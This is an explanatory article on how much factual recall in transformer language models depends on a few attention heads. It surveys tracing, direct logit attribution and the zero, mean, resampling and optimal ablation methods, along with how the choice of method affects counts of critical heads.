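# How Much Factual Recall Depends on a Few Attention Heads, and What That Means for Pruning and Robustness

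## Background: stored facts, attention heads and the question of concentration

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Given "The capital of France is", a well-trained model assigns most of its probability to "Paris", although the word doesn't appear in the prompt. The answer must come from the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. Researchers call this ability factual recall. Most language models are transformers, which are built from a stack of layers. Each layer contains multiple attention heads, small units that work in parallel and carry information from one place in the text to another. Researchers have not settled how much recall depends on a few of these heads, because the experimental results seem at first to conflict.

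Transformers can lose many attention heads with little effect on performance. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, showed this for early models, and Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, found the same in 14 newer ones. On average, they could switch off more than 12% of a model's heads and keep its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, within 1% of the original. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, the share was about 7.5%, or about 25 of 336 heads. But when Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, disabled one shared unit that feeds six heads in the first layer of the same model, accuracy on simple factual questions fell to 1.7%.

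These results are compatible, because a model may well have many idle heads and one it cannot do without. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues looked for heads with almost no output, choosing a new set for every input, while Venkatesh looked for the head whose removal did the most damage. Still, the two findings suggest very different summaries ("attention heads are redundant" and "recall depends on one head"), and choosing between them requires a clear definition of both "recall" and "head".

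### What counts as recalling a fact

Facts are usually written as triples. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses a subject, a relation and an object, $(s, r, o)$, such as (France, *capital of*, Paris). The prompt expresses the subject and the relation, and the test is whether the model supplies the object. Factual recall means producing a fact stored in the weights when the prompt does not contain the answer.

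That last condition matters because models can also answer correctly through in-context retrieval, which means finding a piece of information in the prompt and repeating it. A model given a page about France and asked for the capital may only have to copy it. Some heads seem to specialise in this; *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) describes them as heads for sourcing information already present in the input. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) explains how researchers identify them. They hide an answer in a long stretch of irrelevant text and ask the model a question about it. As the model produces each word of the answer, they check whether a head's strongest attention falls on that same word in the hidden passage. The head's score is the fraction of the answer for which this happens. The score can't be computed for "The capital of France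 is" because "Paris" does not appear in the prompt.

The two abilities are hard to test separately. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) ask some questions with no supporting text, so the model can answer only from its weights. They ask others with the evidence supplied. For example, a question about who wrote *The Eagle Has Landed* comes with a sentence that names Jack Higgins. A correct answer is weak evidence that the model used the sentence, because it may already have had the fact in its weights. They therefore supply evidence for a made-up answer in a further set of questions, and mark the model correct only if it gives that answer.

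By this standard, MMLU does not measure recall cleanly, because the prompt lists the right option alongside the wrong ones and some of the questions depend more on reasoning than on a stored fact. The finding that 25 heads can be removed from Qwen2.5-1.5B is therefore weak evidence about factual recall in particular.

Verbatim memorisation is different from knowing a fact. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) distinguishes knowing that Paris is France's capital from remembering the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France". *FictionalQA* (2025) applies the standard test for memorisation, which is to give the model the first part of a training passage and check whether it produces the rest exactly. It reports that models often learn a fact without being able to recite any document that contained it.

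A model can also store facts but fail to recall them when questioned. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) compared models trained first on invented biographies of 10,000 people and then on questions about them with models trained on both mixed together. Both kinds of model stored the biographies, but those trained in two stages did far worse on questions outside their training set. A memorised paragraph also seems to be stored differently from a single fact. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) describes it as spread over numerous triggers, with no one point that encodes the whole. A finding about which heads matter for recitation therefore may not hold for facts.

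The sentence "The capital of France is Paris" must appear many times in training data, so a model that completes it could be reproducing a memorized sentence rather than retrieving a stored fact. A single prompt is not enough to tell which, though testing the same fact in several wordings helps.

### Tokens, the residual stream and MLP layers

A transformer works on tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives a vocabulary of 151,643 ordinary tokens. At each step the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Longer answers take several steps, which complicates an experiment, so tests of recall often use one-token answers. These can look odd, as in Venkatesh's set of 493 facts, where the correct completion of "The author of 1984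 is" is "George".

Inside the model each token starts out as a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. In the notation of Meng and colleagues, the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$ is

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

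where $a$ is the combined output of the layer's attention heads and $m$ is the output of its MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron). Nothing gets overwritten. A later component can cancel what an earlier one contributed, but only by adding the negative of it. After the last layer, the model computes its prediction from the vector at the final position.

An MLP layer is a small network that processes each position separately. When it processes "France", it has no access to "capital" except through what attention has already brought over. Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions, so recall needs them wherever the facts are stored. In "The capital of France is", the subject is at the fourth position and the prediction is made at the fifth. Without attention, the fifth position would contain only information about "is", and the model could only guess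 what usually follows that word.

### How an attention head works

Each head uses four weight matrices. From the vector $x_i$ at position $i$, three of them compute a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The head takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at every position up to and including its own, and turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices, the formula that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced is

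$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The softmax function produces the weights, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a query or key vector. The scores are divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores make the softmax's gradients nearly zero during training. For each position, the formula gives a weighted average of value vectors. The fourth matrix, $W_O$, converts that average into a vector that the head adds to the residual stream.

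Queries and keys determine where a head gets its information, while values and the output matrix determine what it takes from there and in what form that arrives. Suppose that a head's query at "is" matches its key at "France". Most of the attention weight then goes to the fourth position, and the head carries over whatever $W_V$ extracts there. That could be the identity of the country, its capital, or merely a sign that the token is a name, and the attention weights alone are not enough to determine which.

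Attention weights also do not measure how much a head contributes. Many heads put most of their weight on the first token of the text, and if the value vector there is close to zero, so is the head's output. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used this pattern to find idle heads, they could remove fewer than 5% of heads on average without hurting MMLU scores. They reached the 12% figure by also trying other criteria, the most reliable of which was the size of a head's output.

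The heads of a layer run side by side. Vaswani and colleagues describe them as joined end to end and multiplied by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as giving each head its own slice of the matrix and adding up the results:

$$a_i = \sum_h W_O^h\, r_i^h$$

with $r_i^h$ for head $h$'s weighted average at position $i$. So to ablate a head, which means to switch it off by putting zero or some neutral value in place of its output, is to change one term in a sum. The direct loss is that one term. The full loss can be much greater, because every later layer then works from an altered input.

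### Separate and shared keys and values

In standard multi-head attention (MHA) every head has its own queries, keys and values. This becomes expensive when a model generates text, because for each new token the hardware must load the keys and values of all the earlier ones, for every head. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, proposed grouped-query attention as a remedy. The query heads fall into groups, and each group shares one set of keys and values, known as a KV head. With $h$ query heads and $n_{\mathrm{kv}}$ KV heads in a layer, each KV head serves $r = h/n_{\mathrm{kv}}$ query heads, and Venkatesh writes the result for query head $i$ as

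$$\mathrm{Attn}_i = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_i K_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor}^\top}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}}}\right)V_{\lfloor i/r \rfloor}$$

The half-brackets mean "round down", and $d_{\mathrm{head}}$ corresponds to $d_k$. If $n_{\mathrm{kv}}$ equals $h$, no KV heads are shared and the formula reduces to MHA. Using a single KV head for the whole layer is called multi-query attention.

Ainslie and colleagues measured a large time saving when they converted T5-XXL, a big translation and summarisation model, to use fewer KV heads. With MHA, the model took 1.51 seconds per sample and averaged 47.2 across their tests. With eight KV heads, it took 0.28 seconds and averaged 47.1. With one, it took 0.24 seconds and averaged 46.6. According to Venkatesh, most leading deployed models now share keys and values in this way or a similar one, though MHA is still in use. *ArchSpace* (2026) uses both approaches.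 Its series of models patterned on Qwen3.5 has four to eight query heads per KV head in the full-attention layers, while its series patterned on OLMo3 has as many KV heads as query heads.

Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 layers, each with 12 query heads and 2 KV heads, so $r = 6$. Query heads 0 to 5 use KV head 0, and query heads 6 to 11 use KV head 1. The ratio varies even among small models; *Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift* (2026) lists 7 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 4 for Llama-3.2-1B.

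Each of the six query heads in a group has its own query matrix and its own slice of the output matrix, so each can weigh the tokens differently and add something different to the residual stream. But all six use the same values, so zeroing those values disables all six. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this removes half of a layer's attention. Pythia-1.4B, an MHA model of similar size to which Venkatesh compares it, has 16 heads in each of its 24 layers, so removing one head removes a sixteenth of a layer's attention. Any comparison that counts "one head" in both models is therefore counting a much larger share of a layer in Qwen than in Pythia.

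### Three things "concentrated" can mean

The claim that recall is concentrated in a few heads can mean that a few heads are necessary, that a few are sufficient, or that a few contribute most. Let $N$ be the set of all heads and $P(S)$ the model's accuracy when only the heads in $S$ are switched on and the MLP layers are unchanged. A few heads are necessary if removing some small set $S$ brings accuracy, $P(N \setminus S)$, close to zero. A few are sufficient if $P(S)$ is close to $P(N)$ for some small $S$. A few contribute most if, in the intact model, they supply most of what the heads add to the final residual vector in favour of "Paris".

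An attention head can be necessary for recall without being sufficient. If one head has to bring over the country and another the relation, removing either ruins recall, and neither is enough alone. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for skills such as mathematics and programming in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*. Switching off five heads lowered scores on standard benchmarks by as much as 60 percentage points, yet in preliminary trials a model that kept only its critical heads did poorly. Their definition of a skill excludes tasks that rest solely on factual knowledge, so the result does not automatically apply to recall, though the distinction between necessary and sufficient heads does.

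A head can be necessary for recall without contributing much directly to the answer. For example, a head in the first layer might mark which fragments belong to the same word, which later layers rely on. Its output would not favour "Paris" over "Rome", but recall would fail without it. Conversely, a head near the end of the stack might strongly favour "Paris" and still be dispensable, because other heads also favour it or increase their output when that head is removed.

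Venkatesh reports two main measures for factual recall: the damage from removing the single most important head, and the number of heads that must be removed before the model loses 80% of its performance. Both come from ablation, so the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B shows only that the first-layer head is necessary. It doesn't show whether that head has anything to do with countries and capitals, or whether the model simply cannot process its prompt without it.

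## How heads and MLP layers turn a subject into an answer

Ablation can show that recall fails without a head. To find out what the head does, researchers trace how a working model recalls a fact, intervening on one step at a time. Most of them now describe recall in three stages. First, MLP layers add information about the subject at the position of its last token. Attention heads then move part of that information to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. There, heads and MLP layers raise the score of the right answer above the scores of the alternatives. This account goes back to two papers, from 2022 and 2023, which used different interventions and reached compatible conclusions.

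### Tracing a fact through the layers

Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, three times on each prompt. In the first run the model receives an ordinary prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and they record all its internal vectors. In the second they add random noise to the subject's tokens before the first layer, and the model usually loses the answer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) gives an example in which the probability of "Seattle" falls from 0.923 to 0.001. In the third run they keep the noise but put back one recorded vector, at one position and one layer. If the answer recovers, that vector carries something the answer needs. With $P_*[o]$ for the probability of the correct answer $o$ in the noisy run, the effect of a vector is

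$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 of those points. That position makes sense because tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the subject's last token is the first with access to the whole name. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more.

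Meng and colleagues also restored an early vector at the subject while holding the later MLP layers at that position to their noisy values. The vector then lost its effect, which did not happen when they held attention to its noisy values instead. They proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the model produce the subject's properties, and that attention in higher layers copies the accumulated result to the last token.

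Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) tested the copying step directly in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They used about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 XL answered correctly, and about as many for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They stopped the last position from attending to the subject in a band of neighbouring layers. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect appeared in earlier layers. The relation therefore seems to reach the last position before the subject does.

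They also examined what the subject's vector contains by converting it into a score for each token and taking the top 50. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens for a typical subject also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers at the subject's position reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention there reduced it by less than 30%.

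The subject's vector is rich in associations, but the answer doesn't yet stand out among them. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average among the tokens the vector favoured when attention delivered it to the last position. Geva and colleagues found that attention usually picked it out. In 68.2% of GPT-2 XL's prompts, the output of at least one attention layer favoured the final answer above every other token, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers.

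Some heads also appear to store facts. When attention delivered the answer, the weights of a single head were enough to map the subject's name to that answer in 30.2% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, these mappings were spread across 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the model. Geva and colleagues treat the figure as an approximation because they applied the weights to raw token embeddings rather than the vectors a head actually receives.

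### What later work changed

*Too Late to Recall* (2025) found the same two sites, early layers at the subject and later layers at the end of the prompt, in every language model it tested. But early attention matters more than the first results suggested. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) traced GPT-J and found a strong effect in the earliest attention layers at the subject's last token, probably because heads there join the pieces of the name. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early attention in Qwen models contributes more at this position than MLP layers do.

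The evidence is weaker for the idea that a model stores a fact in one place. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for sets of layers in which every layer was needed to retrieve a fact. Given "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let only the chosen layers process Merkel's name. At the layers in between, they inserted vectors from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" rather than "English", it didn't need the skipped layers.

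In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, most facts needed more than one layer, and these layers were often not adjacent. Most facts also had at least one alternative set of layers that worked, usually a longer one reaching deeper into the model. This may explain why *Does Localization Inform Editing?* found that the layers identified by tracing are often not the best ones to edit when changing a fact. An edit could succeed at any stage the fact has to pass through.

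Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, question whether MLP layers need to store facts. They trained one-layer transformers on invented facts and found that each subject's embedding, its input vector, was roughly the sum of the vectors for its attributes. The MLP only selected the attribute that matched the relation. When they froze the MLP and rebuilt the embeddings around new facts, the MLP retrieved the new facts without retraining. They also proved that a model with as many attention heads as relations does not need an MLP.

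It is unclear how far this applies to large models, where names often span several tokens and no single embedding can hold the facts about a person. In GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues found far fewer of a subject's attributes in its embeddings than in its later vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the same structure might instead form in the middle layers. In that case, the early MLP layers could still store the facts, and later components could select from them.

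### Measuring what one head adds to the answer

The final residual vector is a sum, so researchers can calculate how much of a token's score comes directly from one head. They call this direct logit attribution. The model scores each token $o$ by taking the dot product of the final vector with a vector $u_o$ that belongs to that token. Before doing so it normalises the final vector, which amounts roughly to dividing it by a number $\sigma$. If $a_T^h$ is what head $h$ adds at the last position $T$, its direct contribution to the score of $o$ is

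$$\mathrm{DLA}_h(o) = \frac{a_T^h \cdot u_o}{\sigma}$$

Suppose that vectors have only two entries, that $\sigma = 2$, and that the token vectors are $(1, 0)$ for "Paris" and $(0.5, 1)$ for "Rome". One head adds $(3, 1)$, which contributes 1.5 to the score for "Paris" and 1.25 to the score for "Rome". A second head adds $(1, -1)$, which contributes 0.5 to "Paris" and −0.25 to "Rome". Probabilities depend on the differences between scores, so the second head has three times the effect of the first, with a gap of 0.75 against 0.25, even though the first adds three times as much to "Paris". Together they raise "Paris" by one point relative to "Rome", which multiplies its odds against "Rome" by about 2.7.

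Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, took the method a step further. A head's output is itself a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so its contribution splits in the same way:

$$\mathrm{DLA}_h(o) = \sum_j \frac{\alpha_{Tj}\,(W_O^h v_j)\cdot u_o}{\sigma}$$

Here $\alpha_{Tj}$ is the attention from the last position to position $j$, and $v_j$ is the value vector at position $j$. They applied this to Pythia-2.8B, a larger relative of the Pythia model in Venkatesh's comparison. One example is head 15 of layer 22 (L22H15, counting from zero). On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the head adds 0.397 to "basketball" from the name, only slightly more than it adds to "football" (0.354). From the words of the relation, it adds less to "basketball" (1.026) than to "games" (1.082). In total, it adds more to "basketball" (1.427) than to "games" (1.354).

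Direct logit attribution covers only the direct path from a component to the scores. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) lists three effects it leaves out: normalisation changes the size of contributions from one step to the next, later heads can amplify or cancel what a head adds, and later MLP layers can turn it into something else. The errors are worst for heads in early layers, such as one that joins the parts of a name.

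The method seems sound for direct effects. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared simple attributions with an experiment that replaced a component's output only on its direct path to the scores, and the two sets of results differed mainly in size.

### How weak signals single out one answer

Chughtai and colleagues sorted heads by how much of their contribution comes from the subject and how much from the relation. Subject heads get more than ten times as much from the subject as from the relation, and relation heads do the reverse. They call the heads in between mixed.

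Subject heads add facts about the subject whether or not the prompt asks for them. Some still raise the score of "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads raise the scores of many answers of the right kind, such as many countries, largely regardless of the subject. When Chughtai and colleagues replaced the outputs of the top five relation heads with outputs from prompts about other subjects, performance did not fall on average. MLP layers at the last position behave much like relation heads and do not favour the correct answer over others of its kind.

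None of these signals has to identify the answer alone. In the following invented example for "The Colosseum is in the country of", each group of heads favours two candidates equally:

| Contribution to the score | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Sum | 6 | 3 | 3 |

If these were the only candidates, the subject heads alone would give Italy and Rome 49% each, and the relation heads alone would give Italy and Spain 49% each. Adding the two contributions would give Italy 91%. Pythia-2.8B actually ranks "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third for this prompt, which shows traces of both signals. For the Eiffel Tower, its top three are "France", "Belgium" and "Paris", in that order.

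Chughtai and colleagues compared the groups on 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations. Among the ten heads with the largest direct contributions for each prompt, 37% were subject heads, 33% relation heads and 30% mixed. Subject heads supplied 18% of the answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%, excluding several components that lower the score. Judged by which components contribute most, recall in this model is not very concentrated.

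The table shows why a modest contribution can be necessary. Without the subject heads, Italy ties with Spain, and in a real model it would tie with dozens of countries. Chughtai and colleagues tested this by removing only each group's direct path to the scores, since other components can partly make up for a missing head. Removing this path for subject heads raised the model's loss (its penalty for giving the right token a low probability) by 17% for an athlete's sport but by 250% for a landmark's country. For relation heads, the increase ranged from 11% for a food's main nutrient to 710% for a landmark's country.

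The categories are less distinct in larger models. In Pythia-6.9B, one head that attended only to the relation still favoured the right sport for each athlete. Information about the athlete had already moved to the relation's position, and when Chughtai and colleagues blocked that movement, the head favoured the same sports for everyone. They also acknowledge that the tenfold boundary is somewhat arbitrary.

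### Two routes from subject to answer

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, recalls capital cities. They combined 15 countries with 15 wordings to make 225 prompts. To test a head, they replaced its direct contribution to the final vector with an average over prompts about different countries. Two heads, L9H8 and L10H0, contributed most to the right answer. Both attend mainly to the country, and the more they attend to it, the more strongly its name appears at the last position (correlations of 0.77 and 0.90).

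These heads mostly supply the country. After layer 9, "France" is still more probable than "Paris" at the last position, and the capital overtakes it only after the MLP layer of layer 10. Lv and colleagues separated out the part of that MLP layer's output that does not depend on individual heads. Measured against just the country and the capital, this part points almost exactly from the country towards the capital, with a cosine similarity of 0.946, where 1 would be a perfect match. Yet when they decoded the layer's whole output on its own, both tokens had a probability of about zero, so a researcher relying on direct attribution could easily have dismissed the layer.

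The division of labour is incomplete, because L9H8 can map some countries to their capitals by itself. Its weights do this even when applied to a country's raw embedding. L9H8 is mostly inactive on tasks that don't involve countries, whereas L10H0 is active on many kinds of task and seems to amplify whatever answer is already ahead.

A team at Google DeepMind found a different order of events when it studied how Pythia-2.8B recalls whether each of 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football. The team kept only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. Attention in the first two layers combines the parts of the name. MLP layers 2 to 6 then turn the combined name into a representation that includes the sport. Averaging out all attention from layer 2 onwards during this lookup reduced accuracy only slightly. Heads in later layers, especially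 L16H20, carry the sport to the end of the prompt.

The team tested how much of the later work L16H20 could do by replacing everything after layer 16 at the athlete's name with a simple classifier built from that head's weights. The classifier was right for 98% of the athletes. This is a limited kind of sufficiency, because there were only three options and the rest of the model no longer had to establish that the answer was a sport. But the head is clearly important, since much of the effect of the next five heads came from information that L16H20 had added at the athlete's name. Removing L16H20 would therefore weaken them too. Chughtai and colleagues also list L16H20 as a subject head for sports in the same model.

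In GPT-2 small, heads move the subject to the last position and an MLP layer then converts it into the answer, while in Pythia-2.8B the answer is ready before heads move it. The models differ in size and were tested on different tasks, so it isn't clear which difference explains the contrast. In both models, a few heads carry information from the subject to the last position.

*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) shows that very few attention heads can, in principle, be enough for factual recall. It constructs a one-layer model without MLP layers in which a subject head and a relation head together pick out the right attribute.

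Trained models need a larger network of components. In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) removed connections between the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 Medium one at a time, and kept those whose removal hurt the answer. Less than 10% of the connections preserved over 70% of performance on the facts used to select them, counting an answer as correct if it was among the top ten tokens. Random networks of the same size scored zero on a separate set of facts.

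### Why some relations depend on fewer heads

If heads specialise in categories such as sports or countries, some relations should fit into a single head better than others. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) studied 16 relations in three Llama models and one Qwen model, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt was a sentence with names blanked out, which the model had to fill in from memory. They recorded what every head added to the residual stream just before the model produced the object's name. They then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to identify the sentence's relation from these outputs, using only five examples of each relation.

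The outputs of individual heads were the most informative signal Popovič and Färber tried. In an easier version with five relations at a time, the probe reached 91.09% accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B using these outputs and 86.79% using the combined attention output. With all 16 relations, its success depended heavily on the relation. The table shows some of their results for the same model. Precision is the share of the probe's guesses for a relation that were right, and the counts come from the public database Wikidata.

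| Relation | Distinct objects | Average relations linking the same pair | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| constellation | 88 | 1.00 | 98.8% |
| voice type | 96 | 1.01 | 94.2% |
| crosses (as a bridge does) | 15,572 | 1.09 | 87.9% |
| sport | 2,170 | 1.00 | 76.2% |
| child | 1,216,423 | 2.00 | 47.3% |
| part of | 576,931 | 1.66 | 40.5% |
| spouse | 826,642 | 2.03 | 40.1% |

Relations with few possible objects were generally easier to identify. Popovič and Färber also ranked the heads by their contribution to the probe's decision and counted how many it took to reach 95% of the total. The count was lower where the probe was precise. They conclude that specific relations leave a more concentrated signal in individual heads.

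One plausible reason is that a head can handle a narrow set of answers, such as 88 constellations, but not everything that might be "part of" something else. Another is that two people linked as spouses often have other relations in the database, and if the model represents several at once, their signals may be hard to separate. The number of possible objects can't be the whole explanation, since "crosses" has about seven times as many as "sport" and was easier to identify. Sentences about bridges also tend to use similar words, although Popovič and Färber found that such cues explained only a minority of the probe's errors.

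This is indirect evidence about recall. The concentration was measured in the trained probe, which could rely on one head even if the model uses several. The probe also identifies the relation, not the answer, and the study didn't remove any heads to test whether the model could still recall constellations. The results suggest that removing a single late head should damage recall of specific relations more than general ones, which ablation could test.

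### What this predicts for ablation

Most of the factual content in these experiments comes from MLP layers, but recall also depends on attention to assemble the subject's name and later to carry information to the end of the prompt. A model could therefore fail to answer even with every fact in its MLP layers intact, because a head no longer passes those layers the right input.

The early step looks like the narrower bottleneck. In Pythia-2.8B it takes place in the first two layers, before the lookup begins. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a similar dependence in models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. After the subject was corrupted, restoring the first layer's attention gave a recovery score of 0.238 for the answer, restoring the next eight MLP layers gave 0.781, and restoring both gave 0.943. No single MLP layer scored much above 0.03.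 The store was spread over many MLP layers, but much of the attention those layers relied on was in the first layer.

The later step of moving the answer has more alternative routes. Geva and colleagues found that attention delivered the answer in an average of 2.15 layers per prompt, and Chughtai and colleagues found several types of head contributing at once. Removing one late head should therefore usually weaken the answer without eliminating it. A head like L16H20, which feeds into other heads as well as the final scores, could be an exception.

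The collapse Venkatesh reported in Qwen2.5-1.5B occurred when a first-layer unit was ablated, which fits an early bottleneck. If that unit assembles names from their tokens, removing it should harm recall of facts about "Michael Jordan" more than facts about a one-token subject such as "France". It should also harm tasks that involve no stored facts but depend on words that span several tokens.

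## How researchers find critical heads and count how few are needed

Researchers test these predictions by switching heads off and checking which facts the model can still recall. They have to replace a head's output with something, and their choice of replacement can make the same head look critical or unimportant. The number of heads that seem to matter also depends on how researchers search for them and how they measure failure.

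### Four ways to switch off a head

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a set of prompts, and resampling ablation replaces it with the head's output on another, randomly chosen prompt. Under resampling, a head that normally carries over "France" might supply "Japan" instead.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, separates a head's output on a prompt $x$ into an average and a deviation from it:

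$$a^h(x) = \mu^h + \delta^h(x)$$

Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only $\delta^h(x)$. If later layers depend on the head's average output, zeroing the head harms the model even if its output carries no information about the prompt.

Mean and resampling ablation can instead understate a head's importance. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that both methods preserve whatever stays the same across the chosen prompts. If every prompt asks for a capital city, a relation head's output hardly varies, so replacing it with its average still favours capital cities and the head looks dispensable. For the same reason, performance held up when Chughtai and colleagues replaced the outputs of relation heads with outputs from prompts about other subjects. Averaging over unrelated text would remove the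 relation as well.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of what the head contributed. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement, which may point to the wrong country or produce a combination of signals the model never met in training. To keep spoofing to a minimum, they replace the output with whichever constant does the least damage:

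$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M_a(x), M(x))\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M_a(x)$ is its prediction with the head's output fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart they are. Li and Janson start with $a$ at the head's mean output and improve it by gradient descent. In theory, no replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average, so any extra damage from zeroing, averaging or resampling is spoofing.

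### How much the choice matters

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small using indirect object identification, a task in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the correct name, here "John". For the median head or MLP layer, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Zero ablation therefore made a typical component look about nine times as important as optimal ablation did.

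The choice of ablation method also changed the ranking of components. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with one from a more careful experiment, in which they took replacement outputs from the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

Other comparisons found smaller differences between zeroing and averaging. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, disabled a random half of the individual entries in the head outputs of Mistral 7B. Next-token accuracy fell from about 60% to 49.7% with mean ablation and 48.0% with zero ablation. Most entries are usually close to zero, so the two replacements are similar. Resampling from random or generated text reduced accuracy much further, to between 17.9% and 27.0%.

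Bair and colleagues also found similar results for five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for mathematics. Zeroing them lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, by 40.6 percentage points, and averaging them lowered it by 36.3. One likely reason for the contrast with Li and Janson is that Bair and colleagues picked heads with large effects, while a typical component contributes so little to any one task that spoofing makes up most of its measured effect.

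Li and Janson repeated Meng and colleagues' tracing experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, but hid the subject with an optimal constant instead of random noise. They restored the output of five neighbouring attention layers at the last position. This cleaner method made recall look more concentrated in a few late layers. With noise, the best group of layers recovered 20.2% of the probability of the right answer. With the constant, layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%, while groups centred on layers 15 to 23 fell from an average of 7.0% to 1.7%.

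An experiment can also disable something other than the intended head. After a layer applies its output matrix, every entry of the result mixes contributions from all the heads. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice after this step instead of before it. On a copying task in GPT-2 small, the effects measured by this code had almost no correlation (0.057) with those measured by the correct method, and the two methods' top five heads did not overlap.

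In models with grouped-query attention, Bair and colleagues zero the output of one query head at a time, while Venkatesh disables a whole KV head, so their counts of heads are not directly comparable.

### Testing heads one by one

The most direct way to find critical heads is to ablate each head alone and record the loss in accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so this takes 1,024 evaluations. This method can miss heads that can substitute for each other. If either of two heads can move information about the country to the last position, removing only one doesn't reduce accuracy, so both appear useless.

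Greedy search removes the head whose loss does the most damage, retests the remaining heads, and repeats. Finding five heads this way takes about 5 × 1,024 = 5,120 evaluations. The search accounts for interactions with heads already removed, but it can still miss the backup pair, because neither head stands out until the other is removed. On GSM8K, removing the five heads found by greedy search lowered the model's score by 55.4 points, compared with 47.9 for the top five from single-head tests. The two lists shared three heads.

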